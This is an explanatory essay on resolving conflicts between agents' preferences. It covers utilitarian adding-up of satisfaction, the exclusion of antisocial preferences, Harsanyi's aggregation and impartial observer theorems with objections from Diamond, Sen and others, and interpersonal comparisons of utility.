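# Resolving conflicts between agents' preferences: adding up satisfaction and excluding preferences

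## What it means for agents' preferences to conflict

Two agents' preferences conflict when one prefers one state of the world and the other prefers another. Philosophers and economists mostly study such conflicts from the position of a third party, such as a legislator or a mutual friend, who wants to serve both agents but cannot give both what they want. Utilitarians advise the third party to add up every agent's gains and losses and choose the outcome with the largest total. Other writers, including some utilitarians, hold that the third party should give no weight to certain preferences. The usual example is a sadist's wish to see someone suffer. Excluding that wish seems to be a correction to the utilitarian sum, and it is an open question whether it would make sense for someone who was not adding up preferences in the first place.

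### Preference and satisfaction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is comparative because it ranks X against Y, which liking X does not do. It is subjective because it belongs to some agent, whereas "X is better than Y" need not be any particular agent's view. X and Y are best understood as states of the world, though economists often write of bundles of goods. Whether a woman prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to light a fire or build a shelter, and she cares about the fire or the shelter rather than the materials.

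The definition leaves open why the agent ranks X above Y. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the view that preferences in economics are total evaluations, meaning that they reflect everything the agent thinks relevant, including taste, duty, affection and spite. This is convenient for predicting what people will choose but awkward for deciding whose wishes to serve, because we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the agent ranked Y lower on its merits or because a hated neighbour would have enjoyed it.

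An agent's preferences are satisfied when the world is as she prefers it to be, even if she feels nothing or doesn't know it. The economist John Harsanyi, whose defence of utilitarianism is reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), gives the example of someone who gives a friend a present mainly to please the friend, with his own pleasure secondary. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives cases where satisfaction and pleasure differ more sharply. Some people would refuse to enter a machine that guaranteed them bliss. A monk fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. Deep ecologists may want a wilderness left alone even where no human will ever see it, so their preference can be satisfied without giving anyone pleasure. Tomasik guesses that his own selfish preferences match what would make him feel best about 90% of the time, which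 may be why the difference is easy to overlook. Hedonistic utilitarians add up pleasure and subtract pain, while preference utilitarians add up satisfaction.

### Putting numbers on preferences

To add up satisfaction, the third party needs numbers. A utility is a number that represents how an agent ranks an outcome. The simplest kind, ordinal utility, shows only the order of the outcomes. If someone prefers the seaside to the mountains and the mountains to staying at home, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and 300, 2 and −7 represent them equally well.

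Cardinal utility also measures how much more an agent prefers one option to another. The standard method, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, uses gambles. If we assign the seaside a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, we can find the utility of the mountains by offering the traveller a choice between the mountains for certain and a lottery that yields the seaside with probability p and home otherwise. If she finds the two equally attractive when p is 0.7, the utility of the mountains must equal the lottery's average utility, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Harsanyi applies the same reasoning to an ordinary bet. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the win at least a thousand times as much as he minds losing the $5, although the prize is only two hundred times the price.

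An agent's utilities are fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each represents her preferences just as well. This preserves the ratios of differences between her utilities, but not comparisons with another agent's utilities, because each agent's scale can be changed independently. A utility of 0.7 for one traveller and 0.4 for another is therefore no evidence about which of them cares more. Anyone who wants to add the two together must first make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one agent's gain is larger or smaller than another's.

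The third party can sometimes rank outcomes without measuring the strength of anyone's preferences. According to the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains that this is the weak version. The strong version also counts an outcome as better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. But neither version ranks X and Y if one person strictly prefers X and another strictly prefers Y, which is what it means for their preferences to conflict. Tomasik imagines an unempathic billionaire walking past a homeless girl in the cold. Buying her a coat would not be a Pareto improvement, since he would rather keep the money. Most people would still want him to buy it, so they are relying on something beyond the Pareto principle.

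### What agents conflict over

Agents' preferences can conflict over different things. The simplest conflicts are over a scarce good. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) describes a cake to be shared among people who each want a larger slice, get less from each extra mouthful, and get utility only from their own slice. Since nobody cares what the others eat, their preferences conflict only because the cake is limited, and a second cake would ease the conflict. A utilitarian would move cake between people until one more crumb was worth the same to each of them.

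Other conflicts concern an outcome that the agents must share, such as where a family goes on a joint holiday. Tomasik imagines a universe containing only Chris, who believes he has a duty to build domino towers, and Dorothy, whose one goal is that nobody should build them. More dominoes would not resolve their conflict. Dorothy has nothing against Chris, and would object just as much if the towers went up by accident. Tomasik would weight their beliefs by strength, so if Dorothy holds hers twice as strongly, it gets twice the weight and there should be no towers.

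Preferences can also conflict over how another person lives or fares. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book, and who wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They deny that his wish about her reading is more important because it is stronger, since each person's reading is their own affair. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the term "external preferences" for preferences about what other people get or do. Some are kind, such as wanting the people of one's own town to prosper. The most hostile are antisocial preferences, in which someone wants another person to be harmed for its own sake.

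An observer often can't tell which sort of conflict is occurring. Chang takes from Dworkin the example of a white applicant who favours a law school that excludes black students. He may favour it because it improves his own chances of a place, which makes him a competitor for a scarce good, or because he has contempt for black people. He ranks the two admissions policies the same way in either case. The harm to others doesn't distinguish the two sorts of conflict either. As Sen and Williams observe, a list of antisocial preferences would presumably not include every preference that interferes with someone else's, since ordinary competitors have those too. Antisocial preferences differ in the reason behind the ranking, and utility numbers don't record that reason.

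### Which preferences count, and how to combine them

The third party must decide which preferences to consider and how to resolve conflicts among them. People who argue about conflicts regularly treat these two decisions as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes five common ways to handle conflicting rankings: convert them all to one scale and add, treat every conflict as a tie, go with the majority, weigh them by intuition, or get the parties to change their minds. A person could use any of these methods with or without first excluding some preferences.

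Sen's analysis of utilitarianism helps to keep the decisions apart. He and Williams take the doctrine to be a combination of three claims that one can hold separately:

- Consequentialism: choose actions, rules and institutions by the goodness of the states of affairs they lead to.
- Welfarism: judge the goodness of a state of affairs only by the utilities of the people in it.
- Sum-ranking: judge those utilities only by their total.

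Welfarism and sum-ranking both discard information. Welfarism reduces everything about n people to n numbers. Sum-ranking then adds those numbers into one total, which doesn't show who got what. Sen and Williams complain that individuals matter in this calculation about as much as individual petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

Sum-ranking is the claim that preferences combine by addition. Welfarism implies, among other things, that every preference counts at full strength, whatever its source. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person is a welfarist who rejects sum-ranking. Someone who adds up utilities but leaves out the sadist's still accepts sum-ranking, but is no longer a welfarist. Sen stresses how little it takes to reject welfarism. It is enough to regard pleasure in another's deprivation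 as wrong in itself, to disregard it, or to give it some weight but less than the pleasure of a good meal.

Harsanyi argues from axioms of rational choice that social welfare is a sum or average of individual utilities, but he excludes malice, envy and sadism from those utilities before adding them. Sen and Williams point out that no purely formal property of the preferences explains why these should be excluded. Harsanyi gives a moral reason, that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill.

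### Ten spectators and one victim

Suppose ten spectators want to see a stranger humiliated in public. They have no grievance against him and want his humiliation only for its own sake. Suppose also that all eleven people's utilities are on a common scale, and that each spectator would gain 1 from the humiliation while the victim would lose 8. The total change is 10 × 1 − 8 = +2, so by sum-ranking the humiliation ought to go ahead. If we leave out the spectators' gains, the total is −8, and it ought not to.

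If the same man were taxed instead of humiliated, and the tax lowered his utility by 8 and raised that of ten poorer people by 1 each, the eleven numbers would be the same. A welfarist must therefore judge the tax and the humiliation equally good, apart from any further effects. This example adapts a case of Sen's, retold by Chang, in which a rich man loses the same amount of utility whether a government redistributes his wealth or a poorer man is allowed to torture him for fun.

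Someone who objects to the humiliation can resist it in several ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is to hope that the victim's loss outweighs the spectators' gains, so that the spectators' preference counts in full but loses. If the victim loses 8 and each spectator gains 1, the preference would lose with seven spectators and win with nine, so whether the man is humiliated would depend on the size of the crowd.

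Correcting the preference means replacing it with an idealised one, which the agent would have if fully informed and reasoning well. Harsanyi calls such preferences people's true preferences and distinguishes them from their manifest preferences, which they show in their behaviour and which may rest on mistakes. If the spectators wrongly believed that the stranger was a thief, learning the truth might remove their preference. But these spectators have made no mistake about him, and Harsanyi accepts that an antisocial preference may well be a true one. Any preference that remains after correction is still included in the sum.

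Excluding a preference means giving its satisfaction no weight, however strong it is and however many people share it. Only exclusion protects the victim against a crowd of any size, because even heavily discounted gains can outweigh the victim's loss if enough people share them. If each spectator's gain counts for a tenth of its size, for example, the gains from the humiliation outweigh the victim's loss once there are more than 80 spectators. Chang makes the same point about a far worse case, a population of Nazis who want to be rid of a Jewish minority. If their preference has any weight above zero, a high enough ratio of persecutors to victims makes the total higher when the preference is satisfied.

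So far, only someone who adds up satisfaction seems to need to exclude preferences. The spectators' preference threatens the victim because their combined satisfaction could outweigh his loss. Without a total, that threat seems to disappear. A third party who relies only on the Pareto principle has no ground for calling the humiliation an improvement, since the victim objects. A third party who looks to the worst-off person rejects it because, with all eleven people starting at 0, the worst-off person would be at −8 with the humiliation and at 0 without it. Neither has to ask why the spectators wanted it.

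There are two reasons for doubt. The first is that majority voting counts votes rather than adding up satisfaction, yet the spectators would still win ten to one unless somebody disqualified them. The second is that the philosopher John Rawls, who rejects sum-ranking, still writes, in a passage that Sen quotes, that a person who enjoys seeing others with less liberty "has no claim whatever to this enjoyment". Rawls seems to be excluding a preference without adding up satisfaction. But his citizens agree to a principle of equal liberty before they know what they will enjoy, and it is hard to say whether denying the claim is a separate step in his theory or merely a consequence of that principle.

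## The case for adding up satisfaction

Utilitarians recommended adding up satisfaction long before any of them argued for it. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum up the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person and take the balance. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing in particular. John Stuart Mill offered little more than the remark that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Someone could accept this and still reject simple adding because they think a gain matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off.

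By the 1930s many economists thought the sum of utilities was meaningless, because they no longer believed in cardinal utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived cardinal utility in 1944 with a method of measuring it by gambles. But Weymark (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, reports a near consensus over the following decade that the new numbers were useful for analysing individual choice but irrelevant to social welfare. Harsanyi disagreed, in a two-page paper of 1953 and a longer one of 1955. He opens the longer one, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by conceding that the old idea of welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable utilities had not withstood criticism. He tried to derive the sum from premises that the critics might accept.

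### Choosing as if you might be anyone

Suppose a millionaire says he prefers capitalism because he is rich under it. Harsanyi calls this a personal preference, not a moral judgement. If the man preferred capitalism while supposing that he had an equal chance of being in any position in society, self-interest could no longer bias him, and Harsanyi would call his preference a moral one. This is the idea behind the impartial observer theorem.

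The third party can reason in the same way about any conflict. Say that n people would have utilities U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₙ if she chose a certain option. She imagines a chance of 1/n of being each of them. Her expected utility is then

(1/n)U₁ + (1/n)U₂ + … + (1/n)Uₙ,

which is the average utility of the group. If she is rational in the sense of expected utility theory, she chooses the option with the highest average. As long as every option involves the same n people, the average is just the total divided by a fixed number, so it ranks the options exactly as the sum does. The two can differ when the options contain different numbers of people, and there Harsanyi preferred the average.

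With the ten spectators and their victim, an observer would have ten chances in eleven of gaining 1 and one chance in eleven of losing 8. Her expected gain is (10 − 8)/11, or about 0.18, so she chooses the humiliation, and impartiality by itself doesn't protect the victim.

Harsanyi made clear in 1955 that the observer takes on each person's tastes along with his circumstances, so when she imagines being a spectator she imagines enjoying it, even if she is a decent person who would hate to watch. The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar argument in 1945, in which someone chooses an economy to join without knowing what income he will have there. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, criticises Vickrey's version because the chooser keeps his own preferences, so a person who dislikes fish would give a low score to a society of contented fish eaters.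 Harsanyi's version avoids this fault, but it also counts the spectators' tastes on the same terms as everyone else's.

Mongin also finds a gap between impartiality and equal chances. Harsanyi moves from being impartial to not knowing who you are, and from there to having an equal chance of being anyone. Neither move is compelling, and the second is easier to attack. If I know nothing about the balls in an urn, I can't conclude that half of them are red. Rawls's choosers also don't know their places in society, but he doesn't let them use any probabilities and has them make the worst position as good as possible.

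Harsanyi could instead defend equal chances as a way of treating people equally. That is a better reason, but it assumes the equal treatment that the argument was meant to establish. Mongin thinks the theorem is interesting only if equal treatment follows from the observer's ignorance. He adds that two observers might disagree about whether it is better to be Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry, and so calculate different averages. He concludes that the theorem cannot fully justify the step from impartiality to utilitarianism.

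### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 argument does not use the imaginary change of places, and the third party knows who everybody is. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018) describes Harsanyi as going against the trend of these years, because he asked how people would rank lotteries while other welfare economists assumed that people knew for certain what they were ranking.

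Take a fixed group of people, numbered 1 to n, and a set of possible outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with probability 1. Each person ranks the lotteries. So does "society", which here means only the third party's judgement about which lottery is better overall. Harsanyi's premises are:

1. Each individual's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
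2. Society's ranking obeys them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them. This is Pareto indifference.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions for the individuals (the kind that gambles measure), and let W be one for society. It follows that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and k such that, for every outcome x,

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + k.

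The constant k is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Society therefore ranks outcomes, and lotteries over them, by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better than the other or they are equally good. A third party who declares some conflicts impossible to judge violates this axiom.
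- Transitivity: if a first lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: if one lottery is better than another, it remains better when we mix each of them with the same chance of some third lottery. A traveller who prefers the seaside to the mountains should also prefer a half chance of the seaside to a half chance of the mountains, if in both cases he otherwise stays at home.
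- Continuity: if a first lottery is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is better than the second, and some other gamble between them is worse. A person who would refuse any chance of death, however tiny, for the sake of an ice cream violates this axiom.

Many economists treat these axioms as conditions of rationality for a single person. It is less obvious that society has to satisfy them. Harsanyi argued that someone who looks after other people's interests should be at least as rational as when she looks after her own.

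Pareto indifference applies only when everyone is indifferent between two options, so it never applies when their preferences conflict. But it covers lotteries as well as certain outcomes, which makes it much stronger than it appears.

### A proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using examples of fruit divided between two people, Ann and Bob. They assume a stronger Pareto principle from the start, but Pareto indifference is enough for the main steps.

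Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, and each cares only about their own fruit. On each person's utility scale, a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so an apple is 0.6 on her scale. A strawberry is 0.3 on Bob's. On society's scale, the outcome in which both get coconuts is 0. We want to find W(apple, strawberry), society's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

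Step 1. Compare two ways of using a coin. In the "together" lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the "apart" lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so society is too. Since society's utility for a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes,

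½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides gives

W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

Ann's apple and Bob's strawberry now make separate contributions.

Step 2. Let Bob have a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob is indifferent because his coconut is safe. By Pareto indifference,

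W(apple, coconut) = 0.6 × W(banana, coconut) + 0.4 × 0.

If we write a for W(banana, coconut), Ann's apple contributes 0.6a.

Step 3. Do the same for Bob, with Ann holding a coconut. If we write b for W(coconut, banana), his strawberry contributes 0.3b.

Step 4. Put the pieces together:

W(apple, strawberry) = 0.6a + 0.3b.

The 0.6 is Ann's utility and the 0.3 is Bob's. The same steps work for any other fruit, so society's utility is always a times Ann's utility plus b times Bob's.

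The additive form comes from how expected utility theory handles probabilities. Pareto indifference links outcomes in which people get good things together to lotteries in which they get them separately.

The proof also assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983 that Harsanyi had relied on this without saying so. Preferences about other people don't fit the assumption, since a spectator can't enjoy the humiliation in a world where the victim escapes it. Later proofs drop the assumption, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, so the theorem covers the spectators too. But those proofs use harder algebra and no longer determine a single set of weights.

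### From some weights to equal weights

The proof doesn't show that a and b are positive. Suppose a is 1 and b is −1, so society wants Ann to do well and Bob to do badly. This satisfies Pareto indifference, because whenever Ann and Bob are both indifferent, neither term in the sum changes. Setting b to zero, which means ignoring Bob, also satisfies it.

The strong Pareto principle rules out both. Ann is indifferent between an outcome in which she and Bob both get coconuts and one in which she gets a coconut and he gets a banana. Bob prefers the second outcome, so society must prefer it too. This means that W(coconut, banana), which equals b, is greater than 0. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that a is positive. The weak Pareto principle would not be enough, because a society that counted only Ann's preferences would still agree with everybody whenever they were unanimous.

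To get equal weights, Harsanyi had to add an axiom of symmetry, under which society treats everyone's utility alike. But a weight means nothing until we have fixed the scale. If the weights a and b are both 1 and we decide to measure Ann's utility from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, her weight has to fall to 0.1 to keep the ranking the same, even though she is treated no worse than before.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead use a principle of impartiality, on which an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if people swap levels of well-being and nothing else changes. Choose scales with the weights already built in, so that society adds Ann's utility to Bob's. Now take a high level of well-being H and a low level L. Ann at H with Bob at L must be as good as Ann at L with Bob at H, so

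u(Ann at H) + u(Bob at L) = u(Ann at L) + u(Bob at H).

Rearranging,

u(Ann at H) − u(Ann at L) = u(Bob at H) − u(Bob at L).

Raising Ann from L to H adds exactly as much as raising Bob from L to H. Since this holds for any two levels, the same utility function works for both, and society can add their utilities without weights. This assumes that we can recognise when Ann and Bob are at the same level, which requires an interpersonal comparison. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's theorems, without some such additional premise, lead at most to a weighted form of utilitarianism.

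### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society shouldn't obey the independence axiom. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. On a common scale, whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. The hospital could give it to Ann outright or toss a coin for it. The table adds a third case, a treatment with an equal chance of saving both patients or neither.

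| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney to Ann outright | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss for the kidney | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both saved or both lost | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Someone who ranks lotteries by expected total utility must be indifferent between giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave Bob a fair chance.

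This conflicts with independence. Ann and Bob have equal claims, so giving the kidney to Ann is just as good as giving it to Bob. Independence then implies that a half chance of each is no better than giving it to Ann for certain. Diamond accepted independence for a person choosing on his own behalf and rejected it for society. If he is right, the second premise of the aggregation theorem is false and the proof fails.

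The intuition is strong. Many people would still want the hospital to toss a coin even if the delay reduced the transplant's worth from 1 to 0.98. A sum-ranker has to call the toss a waste of 0.02.

In a 1975 reply, Harsanyi doubted that randomising makes a choice fairer. He added that even if it did, tossing a coin would be unnecessary, because the lottery of birth has already given everyone an equal chance of being either patient. This is unconvincing, because the same reply would excuse a surgeon who gave every kidney to her friends, since anyone might have been born a friend of hers. Harsanyi could still condemn her because favouritism causes corruption and resentment, but he would then be objecting to side effects, which Diamond's case doesn't have.

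A better defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. If it is worse for Bob to lose without a chance than to lose a fair toss, these are different outcomes and should not both be given 0 in the table. If losing a fair toss is worth 0.1, the toss has an expected total of 1.1, against 1 for giving the kidney to Ann, and the sum-ranker can recommend it without violating independence. The defence works well if Bob wants to have had a chance. But if he doesn't care how he lost and we still think the toss was better, the improvement isn't in anyone's utility, and we have given up welfarism in order to keep adding up utilities. A defender who may redescribe outcomes whenever she likes could also explain away any violation of independence, which would leave the axiom with no content.

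The bottom row of the table raises a different problem. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of surviving under both the coin toss and the joint treatment, so Pareto indifference makes the two options equally good, as in Step 1 of the proof. But someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the joint treatment, because neither patient can end up worse off than the other. Greaves cites this as a principled reason to reject Pareto principles for lotteries. Critics also doubt these principles when people agree on a gamble only because they hold different beliefs about it.

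The sum-ranker can point out that neither patient has any reason to prefer the joint treatment. Harsanyi saw the Pareto condition as a way to keep out the interests of a state or culture beyond those of individuals, and an equality that benefits neither Ann nor Bob looks like such an interest. This seems a stronger reply than any he had to Diamond, because in Diamond's case Bob at least has something to gain from the coin toss.

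Harsanyi also endorsed an argument that doesn't involve lotteries, which the economist Marcus Fleming published in 1952. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which of them is better doesn't depend on how everyone else is doing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with a third person, Cat, who likes coconuts. They use a small piece of apple for Ann as the unit of value, and divide Bob's bananas and Cat's coconuts into pieces that each add as much moral value as Ann's piece. Separability ensures that a piece of Bob's is worth the same however much Cat has. Taking a piece of banana from Bob and giving Cat a piece of coconut therefore keeps the overall value the same, and we can repeat this until one person has everything. If Bob had four pieces and Cat three, the outcome is as good as one in which Cat alone has seven, and better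 than any outcome with six.

Diamond's coin is no objection to this argument. Egalitarians will reject separability, though, because they think the value of a gain to Bob can depend on whether Cat is better or worse off than he is. And the "utilities" in the proof are counts of pieces with equal moral value. If gains matter more when they go to the badly off, a hungry man's first piece will be a smaller bit of banana. Someone who gives priority to the worst off therefore also arrives at a sum, so it is unclear what is being added up.

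### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen questioned Harsanyi's argument in the 1970s. Von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers represent a person's choices among lotteries, whereas classical utilitarians wanted to add up welfare, which they took to have its own scale. Sen argued that Harsanyi's premises do not show that the two scales match, so Harsanyi had shown that preferences can be represented by a sum, but not that society should maximise total welfare.

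Suppose we can measure welfare independently, and that Ann and Bob each rank lotteries by the expected square root of their own welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which each person has 5 units of welfare with one in which one person has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is 10 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the square roots add up to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so if Harsanyi's society adds these utilities, it prefers the equal outcome. This is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, so every premise of the theorem can hold even if utilitarianism is false.

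The theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality, and ties them together more tightly than most moral theories do. In the example, if Ann could have 5 units for certain or an even chance of 10 or nothing, she would take the 5, because 2.24 is more than half of 3.16. The same curve that makes her cautious about her own prospects makes society averse to inequality. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and impartiality must therefore care about inequality between people exactly as much as people should care about risk in their own lives.

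Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish Sen's point from a related one that Weymark made in 1991. If we replace every utility u with 10 to the power u, Ann's utility of 2 becomes 100 and Bob's utility of 3 becomes 1,000. Each person's outcomes stay in the same order. Society can now rank outcomes by the product of the new numbers, 100 × 1,000 = 10⁵, and get the same ranking as it got from the sum of the old ones, 2 + 3 = 5. The only reason to prefer the old numbers is the convenience of being able to average them over a lottery. So for Weymark, the fact that society "adds" utilities is no more significant than the fact that it "multiplies" them.

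Harsanyi thought that the numbers measured something real, because a person's attitude to a gamble reflects how much she cares about what she could win or lose. A man who risks his life to escape a despotic government so that he can go to university must want that education badly, and society should give his wish a high priority. This is a fairly good answer for a preference utilitarian, who wants to add up how strongly people prefer things rather than how happy they are. But a more timid man might want the education just as much and still refuse the risk, so his utilities would understate his desire.

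Harsanyi never directly answered Sen's point. He thought Sen was proposing that we choose policies by the sum while refusing to call ourselves utilitarians, and he dismissed this as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves says that Harsanyi clearly failed to grasp the objection, but she thinks he was right not to, because it has no definite content.

Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup" and compares it with a question about boxes. Suppose movers are carrying cubic boxes through doorways, and one asks whether a box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. If "twice as big" means twice the length of a side, it does. If it means twice the volume, the doorway needs to be only about 1.26 times as wide. Ordinary talk of bigger and smaller doesn't settle which is meant. Greaves argues that talk of well-being was like this before the 1940s. People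 could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but "how much better" had no definite meaning. Harsanyi was therefore free to make the term precise using lotteries, much as physicists had to decide what "mass" would mean after relativity.

Greaves's reply depends on the claim that no other scale has a better claim to be the scale of well-being. The known alternatives aren't impressive. One could count the just noticeable steps in happiness between two states, but this assumes that only happiness matters and that every step is the same size. Or one could say that a state of health is worth half as much as full health if two years in it are as good as one healthy year, but this assumes that extra years don't become worth less as life goes on. Sen held that his welfare numbers came from introspection. If Greaves is right, a utilitarian and a prioritarian who both accept Harsanyi's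 premises may rank all outcomes in the same order and disagree only about what it means to be twice as well off.

Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's independent scale of welfare but still try to answer his objection. They imagine a classical utilitarian who has never thought about risk and who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They then ask her to rank lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and a Pareto condition. They prove that if she can do this, each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must increase linearly with that person's welfare.

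The utilitarian third party ranks outcomes that are certain by total welfare, so her utility for an outcome must be an increasing function of total welfare. By the aggregation theorem, it must also be the sum of one term that depends only on Ann's welfare and another that depends only on Bob's. The square root of total welfare meets the first condition but not the second. If Bob's welfare is 0, raising Ann's from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the square root, but if Bob's is 1, the same improvement adds only about 0.41. Given some technical assumptions about continuity and the variety of possible outcomes, only a linear function of total welfare makes Ann's contribution independent of Bob's welfare. It follows that any other third party who meets Harsanyi's conditions, whether or not she began as a utilitarian, must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers.

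Sen could deny that the classical utilitarian can do what Fleurbaey and Mongin ask. Suppose, as before, that people rank lotteries by the expected square root of their welfare. They can each have 4 units for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance that everyone gets 10 and an even chance that everyone gets nothing. They all prefer the certain 4, because its square root is 2 and the expected square root for the gamble is only 1.58. But the gamble gives each person an expected welfare of 5, so a utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare would override them all. She can respect their preferences only if they are neutral about risks to their welfare, or if she gives up either the axioms or ranking outcomes by total welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that their result, if it succeeds, answers Sen without giving utilitarianism an independent foundation.

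Completing Harsanyi's case therefore requires defending risk-neutrality about welfare, which philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis. The hypothesis seems implausible, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing it all is as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer indirect support. Impartiality and the aggregation theorem together imply that one utility function, and hence one attitude to risk, is right for everyone, and neutrality stands out as the symmetrical candidate. This support is weak, because they find the forced agreement about risk incredible, and a critic could just as well take it as a reason to reject one of the premises. They conclude that the question is "not whether to add up, but what to add up".

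### Which preferences enter the sum

For a preference utilitarian, that question includes which preferences to admit, which Harsanyi's premises don't settle. They take each person's ranking as it stands and require only that it be consistent. The spectators' rankings are consistent. If they prefer a 90% chance of seeing the humiliation to an 80% chance, and rank their other gambles consistently, they satisfy the axioms. Under the strong Pareto principle, their utilities then get positive weights.

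The third party can't use the weights to exclude a single preference either, because each weight applies to all of a person's preferences. Setting a spectator's weight to zero would ignore his wish for food and shelter along with his wish to watch. To exclude only the wish to watch, the third party has to replace the spectator's utility function with one that omits that wish before adding up satisfaction.

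This can bring her into conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose a single spectator pays the victim to be humiliated. Watching is worth 8 to the spectator and the fee costs him 8. The victim loses 8 from the humiliation and gains 8 from the fee. Each is indifferent between this arrangement and nothing happening, so by Pareto indifference the two outcomes are equally good. A third party who excludes the pleasure of watching counts −8 for the spectator and 0 for the victim, so she judges the arrangement worse. She can still rely on the aggregation theorem, but only if she applies it to the edited preferences rather than the two men's actual ones.

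Harsanyi removes malice and envy from people's utilities before he adds them. He could likewise tell the impartial observer to ignore the spectators' malice when she imagines being one of them. But his reason would be unrelated to her equal chance of being anyone.

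## Comparing one agent's satisfaction with another's

Two friends, P and Q, must share one of four holidays, a, b, c and d. P likes a and d equally and dislikes b and c equally, so her utilities for the four are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Q's are 0.1, 1, 0.5 and 0. If we add these numbers, a has the highest total, 1.1, ahead of b and d with 1.0 each. If we multiply Q's utilities by ten, they become 1, 10, 5 and 0. These numbers represent his preferences just as well, but b now wins with 10 to a's 2.

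Adding a constant to Q's utilities would not change the ranking, because it would raise all four totals equally. Someone who ranks outcomes for a fixed group by total utility therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero. Greaves and Lederman distinguish unit comparisons from level comparisons in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016). Unit comparisons concern gains and losses. For example, someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. Level comparisons concern how well off people are, such as the judgement that you and I are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. A third party who considers only the worst-off person doesn't need unit comparisons but does need level comparisons, so she must still compare people even though she doesn't add up their satisfaction.

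Doubts about comparing one agent's satisfaction with another's are as old as utilitarianism. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with Bentham himself objecting to adding different people's happiness: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Narens and Luce (1983) trace many economists' scepticism to arguments like that of William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Observing people's choices doesn't help, as *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out, because a person makes the same choices whichever set of numbers we use to represent his preferences.

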